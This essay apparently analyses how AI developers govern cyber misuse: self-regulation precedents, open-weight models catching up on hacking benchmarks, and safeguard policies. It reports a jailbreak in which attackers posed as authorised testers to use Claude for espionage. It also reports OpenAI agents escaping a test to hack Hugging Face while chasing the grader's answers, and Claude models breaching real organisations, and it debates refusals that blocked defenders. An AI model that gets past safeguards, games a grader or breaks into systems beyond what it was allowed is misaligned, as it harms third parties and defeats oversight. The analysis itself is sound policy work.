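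The chemical industry tried to do without such a threat. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the industry's main US trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt. It had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices on matters such as pollution, emergency planning and customer safety.

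The codes required companies to have procedures but did not specify what results they had to achieve. A company had to work on reducing its waste, for example, but chose its own target and could in principle comply by using less office paper. Each member assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive, which no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so by the time of King and Lenox's study.

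King and Lenox tested whether gentle pressure of this kind worked. They used official US records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies, of which between 130 and 160 belonged to the programme. They weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they are, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then measured how far each plant's emissions were above or below the level expected for its size and type of business. This let them compare how quickly members and non-members improved without penalising companies for owning large plants.

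King and Lenox found no evidence that the programme had made its members improve faster. Companies with higher emissions than similar firms had been more likely to belong, as one would expect if membership offered some cover. King and Lenox call this a smoke screen, because outsiders find it harder to tell careful companies from the rest when every company can point to the same code.

The result covers routine emissions, not disasters like Bhopal, which are too rare to compare in this way. The codes also told members to help suppliers and customers improve. If that advice worked, non-members would have become cleaner too, and the comparison would not show the benefit. According to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox himself said that the industry as a whole was getting cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production.

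By 2002 the chemical industry had replaced Responsible Care's old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme that outsiders had to verify. King writes in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that a federal report credited King and Lenox's research with a direct role in helping Responsible Care achieve its promise. A weak voluntary scheme can therefore improve, but in this case it needed outsiders with good data. King and Lenox had that data only because the US government required factories to report their emissions. Nobody collects comparable figures on how often criminals misuse each AI developer's models.

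### Which conditions AI developers meet

King has since concluded that effective schemes discipline their members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation. They also judge compliance clearly and impartially, often with outside inspectors, and give members a place to negotiate new rules. A regulator backed INPO, while Responsible Care in the 1990s had neither outside inspectors nor real penalties. The response to Conficker managed without most of these features, perhaps because the work was urgent and cheap and everyone could see each day whether the addresses were blocked.

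Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that when self-regulation fails, the whole industry often bears the losses, not just the company at fault. This gives companies a motive to start a self-regulation scheme, though they are still tempted to free-ride.

AI developers share a reputation to some extent. *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats* (Crellin, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic checked its own tests and found three similar incidents. But developers have nothing like the common liability of nuclear operators. If criminals use a Chinese open-weight model to attack a port, American developers will not have to help pay for the damage, nor will Chinese developers if the model is American.

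The nuclear comparison is weaker still for people outside the United States. INPO's threat worked because the regulator could close a plant, and that regulator exists to protect people who live near American reactors. A hospital in Kenya attacked with an American AI model cannot count on a US agency to act on the harm. A regulator that backs up private safeguards therefore helps foreign victims only if its duties include them or if measures that protect Americans also protect them.

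### What developers share through the Frontier Model Forum

The main body for cooperation among AI developers is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that the companies support. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists six members, all American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list includes none of the Chinese companies that release the strongest open-weight models, which are the hardest to recall.

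In March 2025 the Forum announced an agreement among its members to share information. It also runs a fund for independent safety research. According to OpenAI, the companies use the Forum to develop a common understanding of how attackers might use AI, where they get stuck and how much a model could help them. OpenAI says it does this work because it expects criminals to be able to misuse any frontier model, including its competitors'. Cyber Security News reports that OpenAI has also backed a hub for coordinating cyber defence in real time.

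The information-sharing is voluntary, and Felstead found very few public details of how it works. Outsiders therefore can't tell how quickly one member warns another about an attacker, whether a member that keeps quiet faces any consequence, or whether a warning ever reaches a foreign target. On the public evidence, the Forum resembles Responsible Care more than INPO, because companies can exchange good practice there but nobody outside can see whether they follow it.

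Felstead thinks companies could achieve more by working with each other directly. They could test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in a pilot exercise in 2025. They could also report accidents and near misses to one another, pool computing power for safety work, or agree to pause development if a model crosses a danger threshold. He identifies US antitrust law as the obstacle, because it restricts agreements between competitors.

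He discusses four possible problems: restricting output, fixing prices, dividing up markets and sharing commercially sensitive information. An agreement to pause is the clearest example of restricting output, because competitors would jointly keep a product from their customers. Detailed test results could be commercially sensitive if they revealed what a rival was about to release.

The possibility of an investigation may deter companies from cooperating, even if a court would approve the cooperation. Until 2024, the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law had joint guidelines recognising that competitors sometimes need to work together and that consumers can benefit. That year, Anthropic asked regulators to explain what safety cooperation the law allows. Felstead suggests new guidance, or legislation modelled on existing protections for information-sharing and joint research.

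Antitrust law only partly explains the gaps in voluntary coordination. AI companies already exchange some information and have tested each other's models, so the law has not prevented milder forms of cooperation. It is a greater obstacle to making promises that cost money and punishing companies that break them. King and Lenox observed the same problem in the chemical industry, where antitrust rules limited the penalties that companies could impose on one another. INPO avoided this problem by leaving punishment to a public regulator. AI developers would first need such a regulator to do the same.

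### How far developers believe in voluntary action

Developers' own statements only partly support the idea of voluntary protection. In late August 2026, more than 100 companies signed OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. The signatories later numbered more than 150, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, several large banks and Hugging Face, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access*. German companies such as SAP and Deutsche Telekom also signed.

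The letter warned that AI-enabled attacks would become far more common and sophisticated within months, and that defenders had limited time to prepare. It asked every organisation to treat cyber defence as an urgent matter for its leaders. It also asked security companies to help operators of essential services install AI tools and check that repairs worked. AI developers were to provide access to models, training and "significant funding", and to tell software makers privately about the flaws they found.

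It also asked governments to pay for the defence of services that could not afford it, coordinate the response to attacks around the world and make attackers suffer consequences. Crellin notes that the US government had cut the staff of its cybersecurity agency, CISA, by about a third the year before. The cut helps the case for private action, since a hospital cannot rely on an agency that has lost so many people. But the companies were asking governments for something they did not expect to supply on their own.

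The letter set no deadlines and named no sum, so nobody could later show that a signatory had broken its word. Several security specialists criticised it in CPO Magazine's *“Limited Window” to Harden Cyber Defense Against AI Requires a Collective Effort*. John Strand, who owns Black Hills Information Security, liked the proposal to share more information about attacks, but asked why companies that earn billions from security did not offer free threat information to everyone and free protection to poor municipalities.

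Donald McFarlane, an adviser to the security company Xcape, saw an industry announcing an emergency and expecting governments to buy its solution. He wanted money to go first to basic measures, such as keeping backups and taking the controllers that run industrial machinery off the public internet.

Jake Williams of IANS Research objected that AI companies had recently lost control of their own models and now wanted people to believe that attacks were inevitable. That is a little unfair to the letter, which says defenders can still gain the advantage if they act soon. But his point about the conflict of interest is still valid, because companies that sell both the models and the defences against them benefit when customers are worried.

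A week later, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) promised $1 billion in subsidised access to the company's cyber models and products, with training and technical help. The support is for organisations with small security budgets, including water utilities, local governments and community banks, and OpenAI wants them to use it within six months. As Olson's theory roughly predicts, a very large company is paying for protection that smaller organisations could not buy. Much of the support is OpenAI's own services, so it may cost the company less than $1 billion, but a utility that could not otherwise afford them still gains.

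The offer also shows that when protection is voluntary, the company decides who receives it and for how long. OpenAI began with the United States and said it would extend the programme to "partner countries" in the following weeks. A utility in a country that is not a partner has no right to ask for help, and a utility that receives help cannot insist that it continue after the six months.

At the end of September, President Trump and the leaders of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. In *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, a critical commentary, Görgen (2026) describes it as self-regulation with the state's approval. By his account, it recommends internal controls, leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties. He adds that governments in the poorer parts of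 the world could only watch. Responsible Care had the same weakness in the 1990s, when only a company's own employees checked its report.

OpenAI then asked for more than voluntary action. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of policy proposals released on 21 October 2026, calls on governments to require AI developers, companies that host models, companies that build services on them, and users to secure the systems they control. It cites the July break-in at Hugging Face as evidence that the whole industry needs stronger standards.

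Two other parts of OpenAI's programme also rely on government. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the earlier blueprint in the series, proposes a stronger role for CAISI, the US government's centre for testing advanced AI, and a national framework based on existing state laws. To slow development when safety falls behind, the October document favours joint action by the companies combined with government measures that change their incentives.

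OpenAI may benefit from the regulation it requests, so its request is not proof that regulation would work. Rules for every developer would also bind its cheaper competitors, and a single national framework may suit it better than a different law in each state. But its proposals do suit a weakest-link problem, because they would bind careless companies too. It is also hard to cite OpenAI in support of the claim that voluntary measures are enough, because it has offered money and technology and still wants governments to make security compulsory.

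## Whether one company's safeguards matter when rival models can do the same

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case of a developer cutting off attackers who were using its model. In September 2025 the company noticed a group, which it later linked to the Chinese state, using Claude to try to break into organisations in several countries. The group's roughly 30 targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and a few of the intrusions succeeded.

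The attackers had written software that divided each intrusion into small technical jobs and passed them to Claude. They told the model it was doing authorised tests for a security company. People picked the targets and approved the main steps, such as when to start breaking in and which data to take. Claude did the rest, an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It scanned the networks, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted the files it found. Some of the passwords Claude reported did not work, so the attackers had to check its results.

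Over about ten days, Anthropic closed the group's accounts, warned the organisations under attack and passed information to the authorities. The warnings may have helped as much as the bans, because an organisation that knows about an intruder can change its passwords and search its network. Both came too late for victims whose data the group had already taken. After the bans, the attackers still had their own software, their target list and hacking tools that were mostly free for anyone to download. They could have connected all of this to another company's model, perhaps after some rewriting, but no public evidence shows whether they did.

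The group could have run a free Chinese model on its own computers, where no developer would have seen its activity. It used a monitored American service instead, which suggests it thought Claude was enough better than the alternatives at the time to justify the risk of discovery. One case can't establish this, especially since Anthropic sees only the attackers who choose Claude. But if the guess is right, the value of one company's safeguards depends on how much worse the models without safeguards are.

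### Tests of a freely available rival

The nearest substitute for a closed model is often another closed model. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network designed by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. Within a month, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had succeeded in two of ten, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), and it did better than Mythos on a range of capture-the-flag tasks.

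A closed rival model like OpenAI's only partly undoes Anthropic's restraint, because OpenAI also monitors its customers and closes accounts. Open-weight models are a harder problem, because their developers can't monitor or ban the people who download them.

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released such a model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. It first offered K3 as a service and later published the weights, as TechInformed confirms. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week after the launch, before Moonshot published the weights.

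One of the tests was ExploitBench, which uses 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model gets a known vulnerability and has to turn it into a working exploit. It earns credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program, to reading and changing its memory, to running arbitrary code on the target's machine. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for the previous best open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. The leading US models averaged 76%, according to Shen (2026) in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

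The difference was larger for the most severe outcome, running code of the attacker's choice on the target. K3 achieved this on none of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models averaged 20. Such an exploit can take over the computer rather than just crash the browser.

K3 came closer on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so six and seven times. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once somebody had given it a way in. They also noted that the test was easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the network, there was no penalty for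 setting off alarms, and the designers had deliberately left a route through.

The testers switched off the American models' usual safeguards, which are on in the versions the public uses, to measure the models' full ability. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The scores therefore compare the models' abilities rather than how much help a criminal could get from them. A weaker model that never refuses may be more useful to someone who cannot get past a closed model's safeguards.

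### How far behind the open-weight models are

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimates that the latest open-weight models trail closed models by four to seven months. AISI matched each open-weight model with the closed model that had performed about as well and compared their release dates. It had measured a gap of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

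The range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or taking a program apart to see how it works, GLM-5.2 did about as well as models released four months earlier. On simulated networks, where a model has to keep a plan going over many steps, it matched a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI put less weight on the network result because it rested on fewer tests. It also thought its setup slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since it had made no special effort to get the best out of them. CAISI, the US testing body, broadly agreed. It judged GLM-5.2 probably the strongest open-weight model at cyberattacks when it appeared, but significantly weaker than the best closed US models.

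GLM-5.2 held that position only until August, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Z.ai had trained the new model specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A month later, Anthropic researchers tested it and found that it could build complete exploits without human help, the ability that had led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). Abdullahi's *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (2026) presented the results as a sign that the two models were now close.

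Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that open release is dangerous. But independent tests also found GLM-5.3 to be strong. The security research company Irregular reported that the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an openly available model. GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

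The research group Epoch AI combines many cybersecurity tests into one index. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on it in October, between GPT-5.4 with 157 and GPT-5.5 with 162. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) put the open-weight models six to seven months behind, and warned that some scores came from only a few tests. That gap looks longer than some of AISI's figures partly because Epoch AI counted back from October, when it made the comparison. AISI measures from one release to the next, and by that method GLM-5.3 was four or five months behind.

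The latest comparison, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), is from 8 December. It covers Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October with weights following in November, and Anthropic's Mythos 5, from June. On a small simulated network with stronger security than The Last Ones, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. With so few attempts, a difference of one is not meaningful, so it is fair to treat the models as level.

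| Open-weight model | Closed models with similar results | Months between releases |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on short tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on simulated networks | 4 to 7 |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026) on Epoch AI's index | 4 to 5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) on new simulated networks | 4, or 5 until the weights came out |

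The closed models have meanwhile moved ahead. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could complete Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted attack route. A week earlier, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that those two OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed, again with their safeguards disabled.

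Open-weight models have stayed roughly half a year behind closed ones as both have become more capable. In July, the best open-weight model could not build a single exploit of the most severe kind on ExploitBench. By November, anyone could download a model that performed about as well on simulated networks as one Anthropic had been restricting since June. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed ones in 2027, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026).

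### Rivals' own restraint

Chinese developers show some concern about these risks. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, and at first gave the model only to selected security partners. It also trained the model to refuse malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. Baptista and Chen quote an observer who saw this as a sign that Chinese companies were getting better at managing the risks of open-weight models.

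Two weeks is short compared with the months that Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. The protections were also weak, and Fasano and colleagues got past them most of the time with simple techniques that failed against safeguarded Claude models. Even good protections would have been hard to keep in place after the release, because screening and monitoring work only on computers the developer controls.

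Z.ai's case for releasing the model anyway deserves some weight where people abroad are concerned. It argued that advanced defensive tools should go to small security teams and the programmers who maintain free software, not only to customers of a few closed companies. A bank in a country outside Anthropic's programmes can download GLM-5.3 but cannot use Mythos. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself against OpenAI's runaway models in July, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, has said that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more.

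The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes the AI safety researcher Henry Papadatos, who calls that claim overstated. He points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital cannot. An open-weight model gives both the same tool, but the gang needs only one success, whereas the hospital needs staff who can run the model and fix the flaws it finds. Hugging Face, an AI company, had such staff. The release probably helps attackers sooner than it helps most hospitals, in any country.

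### Copying a model and stealing one

Rivals catch up in several ways, and a developer can obstruct only some of them. A company that relies on distillation still needs a capable model to start from and computers to train it on, and it can learn only from the answers it collects. The original developer can make distillation harder by closing suspicious accounts, limiting how fast customers can send requests and hiding the model's intermediate reasoning.

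The three US agencies that named six Chinese companies in September 2026 treated distillation as an organised campaign against American developers. Chinese officials had already defended it as a standard technique in talks in July, Reuters reported in November. Reuters also quoted an unnamed US official as saying that Washington considered distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

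If Chinese models are good at hacking mainly because their developers copy American models, American developers can slow the spread of this capability by protecting their services better. But better protection will do little to delay Chinese companies if they can develop the same capability themselves.

In an April memorandum, the White House said that copies made by distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original", although they may look similar on selected tests. Kimi K3 seemed to fit this description. After its release, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model, and The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why K3 was so much weaker at exploits than at other things. A plausible reason is that Fable refuses many requests for help with attacks, so a company copying its answers would collect few good examples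 of hacking. If that is right, safeguards against misuse also offer some protection against copying.

But K3's weakness did not last. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, had already argued in April that distilled models were no longer consistently inferior, and gave the cybersecurity skills of GLM-5.1 as an example. Z.ai's account of GLM-5.3's training also suggests that copying does not fully explain such skills. A model that practises attacks in a simulated environment can learn from whether they work, without imitating an American model. Distillation may have given Chinese developers a better starting point, but stopping it now would not prevent them from training models this way.

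Theft of weights is rarer but would have a more abrupt effect, because the thief gets the complete model at once, without the usual delay of several months. A thief today could get a model able to break into networks that no open-weight model tested by AISI has breached.

In its 2024 study of the problem, which introduced the five security levels, RAND considered level 5 out of reach at the time and expected companies to need help from national security agencies to get there. Frontier developers have still not reached it. To stop a determined intelligence service, a developer would have to take measures that also slow down its own researchers, such as isolating the computers that hold the weights. Its less careful competitors would avoid that slowdown.

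Who is harmed by a theft of model weights depends partly on who steals them. An intelligence service would probably keep the weights secret and use them against ministries, defence companies and other governments' networks. It would have little reason to share them with criminals who attack clinics. But nobody should rely on that secrecy, because the weights could leak, as the NSA exploit used in NotPetya did. For an ordinary hospital, a model that anyone can legally download is a more immediate danger than one stolen by an intelligence service.

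### Safeguards that depend on what rivals do

Developers' safety frameworks account for the possibility that a competitor might release a dangerous model without protection. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework let the company relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to judge that doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and keep its protection stronger than the other developer's.

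Google DeepMind made a broader reservation in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It said its adoption of the measures might depend on other developers adopting similar ones, because the measures would protect society only if all relevant organisations took them.

The Anthropic clause that Mengesha noted also required the company to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy, separating the measures it planned to take regardless of what its competitors did from those it recommended for the whole industry.

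There is a good argument for such clauses. Strict safeguards sometimes refuse a maintainer who wants to test her own software. While nobody else offers the capability, they also provide real protection. Once criminals can download an equally capable model, continuing to refuse mainly hurts the maintainer. Kimi K3.1 Pro is arguably such a model for some of the tasks that Mythos 5 can do. A developer could reasonably loosen its rules for those tasks and keep them tight for attacks that only the newest closed models can carry out.

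The danger is that each company treats the others' standards as its own baseline. Suppose three developers have safeguards of strength 9, 7 and 3 on a scale of ten. If a company only has to be more careful than the competitor that prompted the change, the first two could drop to 4. Both would have kept their promises, but the average strength would have fallen from over 6 to under 4. OpenAI's condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI decides whether it has met the condition, and the people in other countries who would bear the extra risk have no part in that decision.

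Developers also have to decide whether a rival's model is comparable, which depends on the test they use. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which measures how well a model finds known vulnerabilities, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5. A company wanting to relax its safeguards could have cited that result in August, although the same model ranked behind the leaders in Irregular's scenarios and on Epoch AI's index. A clause that named its tests in advance, or left the judgement to a body such as AISI, would be harder to abuse.

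So far the American companies have not rushed to match the weakest safeguards. Martin says they are tightening their controls, and on 8 December Anthropic said it would stop all customers from using Claude for work on breaking encryption. Commercial and political pressure may explain some of this caution. The clauses will be properly tested when a developer is losing customers to a permissive rival and can cite a benchmark on which the two models score equally.

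### What a few months are worth

Supporters of safeguards can argue that delaying attackers' access is valuable even if rivals will catch up. Fasano and colleagues make this argument for Project Glasswing, whose partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had access to a similar model. AISI also treats the delay as time for defenders to prepare.

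The benefit of a five-month lead depends on whether repairs reach users in that time. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, in a controlled test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six versions of the Firefox browser at about $1,000 each by studying patches that had not yet reached users. A bank that updates its computers in a week benefits much more from the lead than a clinic that updates once a year.

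The lead also protects well-defended organisations for longer than weakly defended ones. A bank with a good security team may be safe from Kimi K3.1 Pro and vulnerable only to something like GPT-6.2 Astra, so it benefits as long as OpenAI keeps that model under control. A small utility with old software may already be vulnerable to K3.1 Pro, and restricting a more powerful model doesn't restore the protection it has lost. People in poorer countries are likely to benefit less from the lead, because their organisations are more likely to resemble the utility.

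Safeguards also create more work for attackers. Somebody who wants to misuse a closed model has to open accounts, disguise the purpose of each request and start again after a ban. Every request leaves evidence that the developer can pass to victims and the police. These obstacles probably put off many amateurs.

An attacker can avoid most of a company's safeguards by using an open-weight model, which can be cheap to run. At advertised prices, a full attempt on the test network The Last Ones cost about $85 with the older Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek also got the least far. Kimi K3.1 Pro needed about $42 for each successful attack on AISI's newer networks. An attacker who wants privacy also has to buy or rent powerful servers, which would deter some people, but the expense is modest for a gang that can demand thousands of dollars from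 each victim.

Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, thinks these models are dangerous because people can use them privately. Criminals already buy stolen passwords, malware and payment services from one another, so no single task holds most of them back. A private model could help with all of these tasks together, and one person could supervise several AI agents as they break into networks. Saxe thinks developers have concentrated on the most capable models, when a somewhat weaker one that nobody can monitor may do more damage. But this argument is a forecast of how criminals will behave, which test scores can't confirm.

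### The length of the lead and the habits of attackers

How much harm a company prevents by blocking attackers from its model depends on how many switch to another model and how well they do with it. Suppose 100 attackers would each have succeeded with a closed model, and its safeguards stop them all. If 60 switch to an open-weight model that works half as often, 30 attacks succeed and 70 are prevented. If the open-weight model then catches up, 60 succeed and 40 are prevented. If all 100 switch to an equally good model, the safeguards have only delayed the attacks by the time it took to switch.

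Tests already give a rough idea of how well the substitutes work. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 succeeded about a sixth as often as the best closed models in July. The open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on one of the newer networks but still had no success on Zero Energy. Each figure applies to a particular kind of target, and none of these networks had people defending it. To learn how long the closed models' lead lasts, testers would have to repeat the comparison with every major release on networks that react to an intruder. They would also have to test the closed models with safeguards on, as an attacker would find them.

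Much less is known about whether banned attackers switch to rival models. Developers publish examples of the attackers they catch. A catalogue entry for Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report, for instance, lists 37 groups under the company's own tracking codes, but such lists don't show what the groups did after they were banned. If developers shared the groups' server addresses and malware with competitors, hosting companies and investigators working for victims, they could see whether the same people reappeared and which model they were using.

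Groups that run a model on their own machines would be the hardest to follow, because no company would have a record of their requests. Investigators would have to rely on the scripts left on victims' computers and on changes in the speed of the attacks. If most banned groups resumed their attacks within days and broke into as many networks as before, one company's safeguards would give people abroad little beyond an early warning. If many gave up or needed months to recover, the safeguards would be worth having even when a capable rival model was free to download.

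## When a developer's own tests break into another company

In July 2026, several OpenAI models got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. OpenAI was measuring how well the models, running with reduced safeguards, could attack software. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which a model must turn a known flaw into a working exploit.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary of the company's investigation, says that most of the agents (copies of a model, each working on its own task) had already found the correct answer by cheating. They wrongly believed the grader required more, so they kept attacking Hugging Face, which did not raise their scores.

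### What the models took and who noticed

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of at least one. They downloaded four private code repositories, read a limited amount of internal data, and collected passwords and keys for the company's cloud accounts, private network and messaging system. On four other services, they used accounts whose passwords were already exposed on the internet.

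Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets on the company's site. Programmers in many countries build products from those files, so a tampered file could have spread through their products much as NotPetya spread through Ukrainian accounting software.

Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's technical report together show who knew what, and when:

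| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging unauthorised messages and instances of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads OpenAI staff to the ExploitGym test, but they let it continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI investigates after agents knock an internal service offline; cyber tests resume on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
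| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose models were responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | OpenAI receives an alert about suspicious activity on its own network |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence, and OpenAI tells Hugging Face that its models were probably responsible |
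| 21 July | OpenAI identifies itself publicly |

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, through a monitoring system that uses AI to pick out serious warnings. The company then closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen passwords and reported the attack to the police, all before it knew the cause.

OpenAI discovered the Hugging Face break-in while investigating the alert of 19 July, which concerned an attack by the agents on OpenAI's own research network. The technical report describes that attack as separate from the events that led to the break-in. During the investigation, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' stored files and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's network after 13 July, Hugging Face might have waited much longer for an explanation.

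The later timeline shows that OpenAI had several chances to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face, and the company accepts that some of the early signals should have prompted a faster response. Early reports gave OpenAI more credit than the timeline supports. On 21 July, Kahn and Forlini (2026) wrote in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* that OpenAI had detected the attack and contacted Hugging Face to disclose it.

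The incident was a clear failure under the no-added-harm standard. Choosing a baseline is usually difficult, but it is easy here because the intrusion would not have happened without OpenAI's test. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or interrupt its products, so a company that cared only about its own customers could almost count it as a success.

### Safeguards that blocked the victim

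Hugging Face wanted AI models to help analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried leading commercial models, which run on their developers' servers, but the developers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. It ran the model on its own computers, so the stolen passwords in the log stayed inside the company.

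This was a second externality, because developers add such safeguards to stop criminals, but here they hindered a victim. Hugging Face tried to defend itself with models that still had their safeguards, although OpenAI had reduced those on the models that attacked it.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) considers this part of a wider problem. In *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, he argues that developers are increasingly limiting how much their best models can help people protect software, partly because the US government has threatened export controls. For example, when he asked Anthropic's Fable 5 to proofread his article about the incident, it passed him to a less capable model. Chinese open-weight models appear to have no such limits, and users can probably remove any that exist. Restrictions meant to make people safer may therefore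 be making them less safe.

Hugging Face drew a milder conclusion. It wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and advised defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

The main reply to Willison is that developers can vet defenders. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which Kahn and Forlini say offers a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer restrictions on cyber work. But it did so only after the attack, even though Hugging Face is one of the best-known companies in AI. A hospital in Indonesia would be even less likely to have joined before an attack.

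Vetting during an attack would have to be very quick. The agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face server to controlling parts of several clusters in under 13 hours. Developers could approve emergency security firms in many countries beforehand, so that a victim could get help through one of them without being vetted itself.

Willison has shown that safeguards can obstruct defenders, but not that they do more harm than good. Hugging Face had a workable substitute, and nobody has counted how often refusals delay defenders compared with how often they stop attackers.

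### Anthropic, Meta and a German wiki

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes a review of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three unnamed organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April.

Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. But the models could access the internet because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company whose test environment Anthropic was using. The models mostly assumed that the real systems they found were part of the exercise.

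At one organisation, Claude took passwords and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. It continued after recognising that the company was real. In another case, Claude published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran in about an hour. One of those systems belonged to a security company that Claude had not meant to attack. In the remaining case, a model broke into an organisation's web application but stopped when it realised that the target was not part of the test.

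Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July, three days after identifying the incidents. Neither of the two it reached had noticed anything, and it was still trying to contact the third. Hugging Face's quick detection is therefore a poor guide to how quickly most victims would detect an intrusion. An organisation without good monitoring may learn of one only if the developer looks for it and chooses to tell them.

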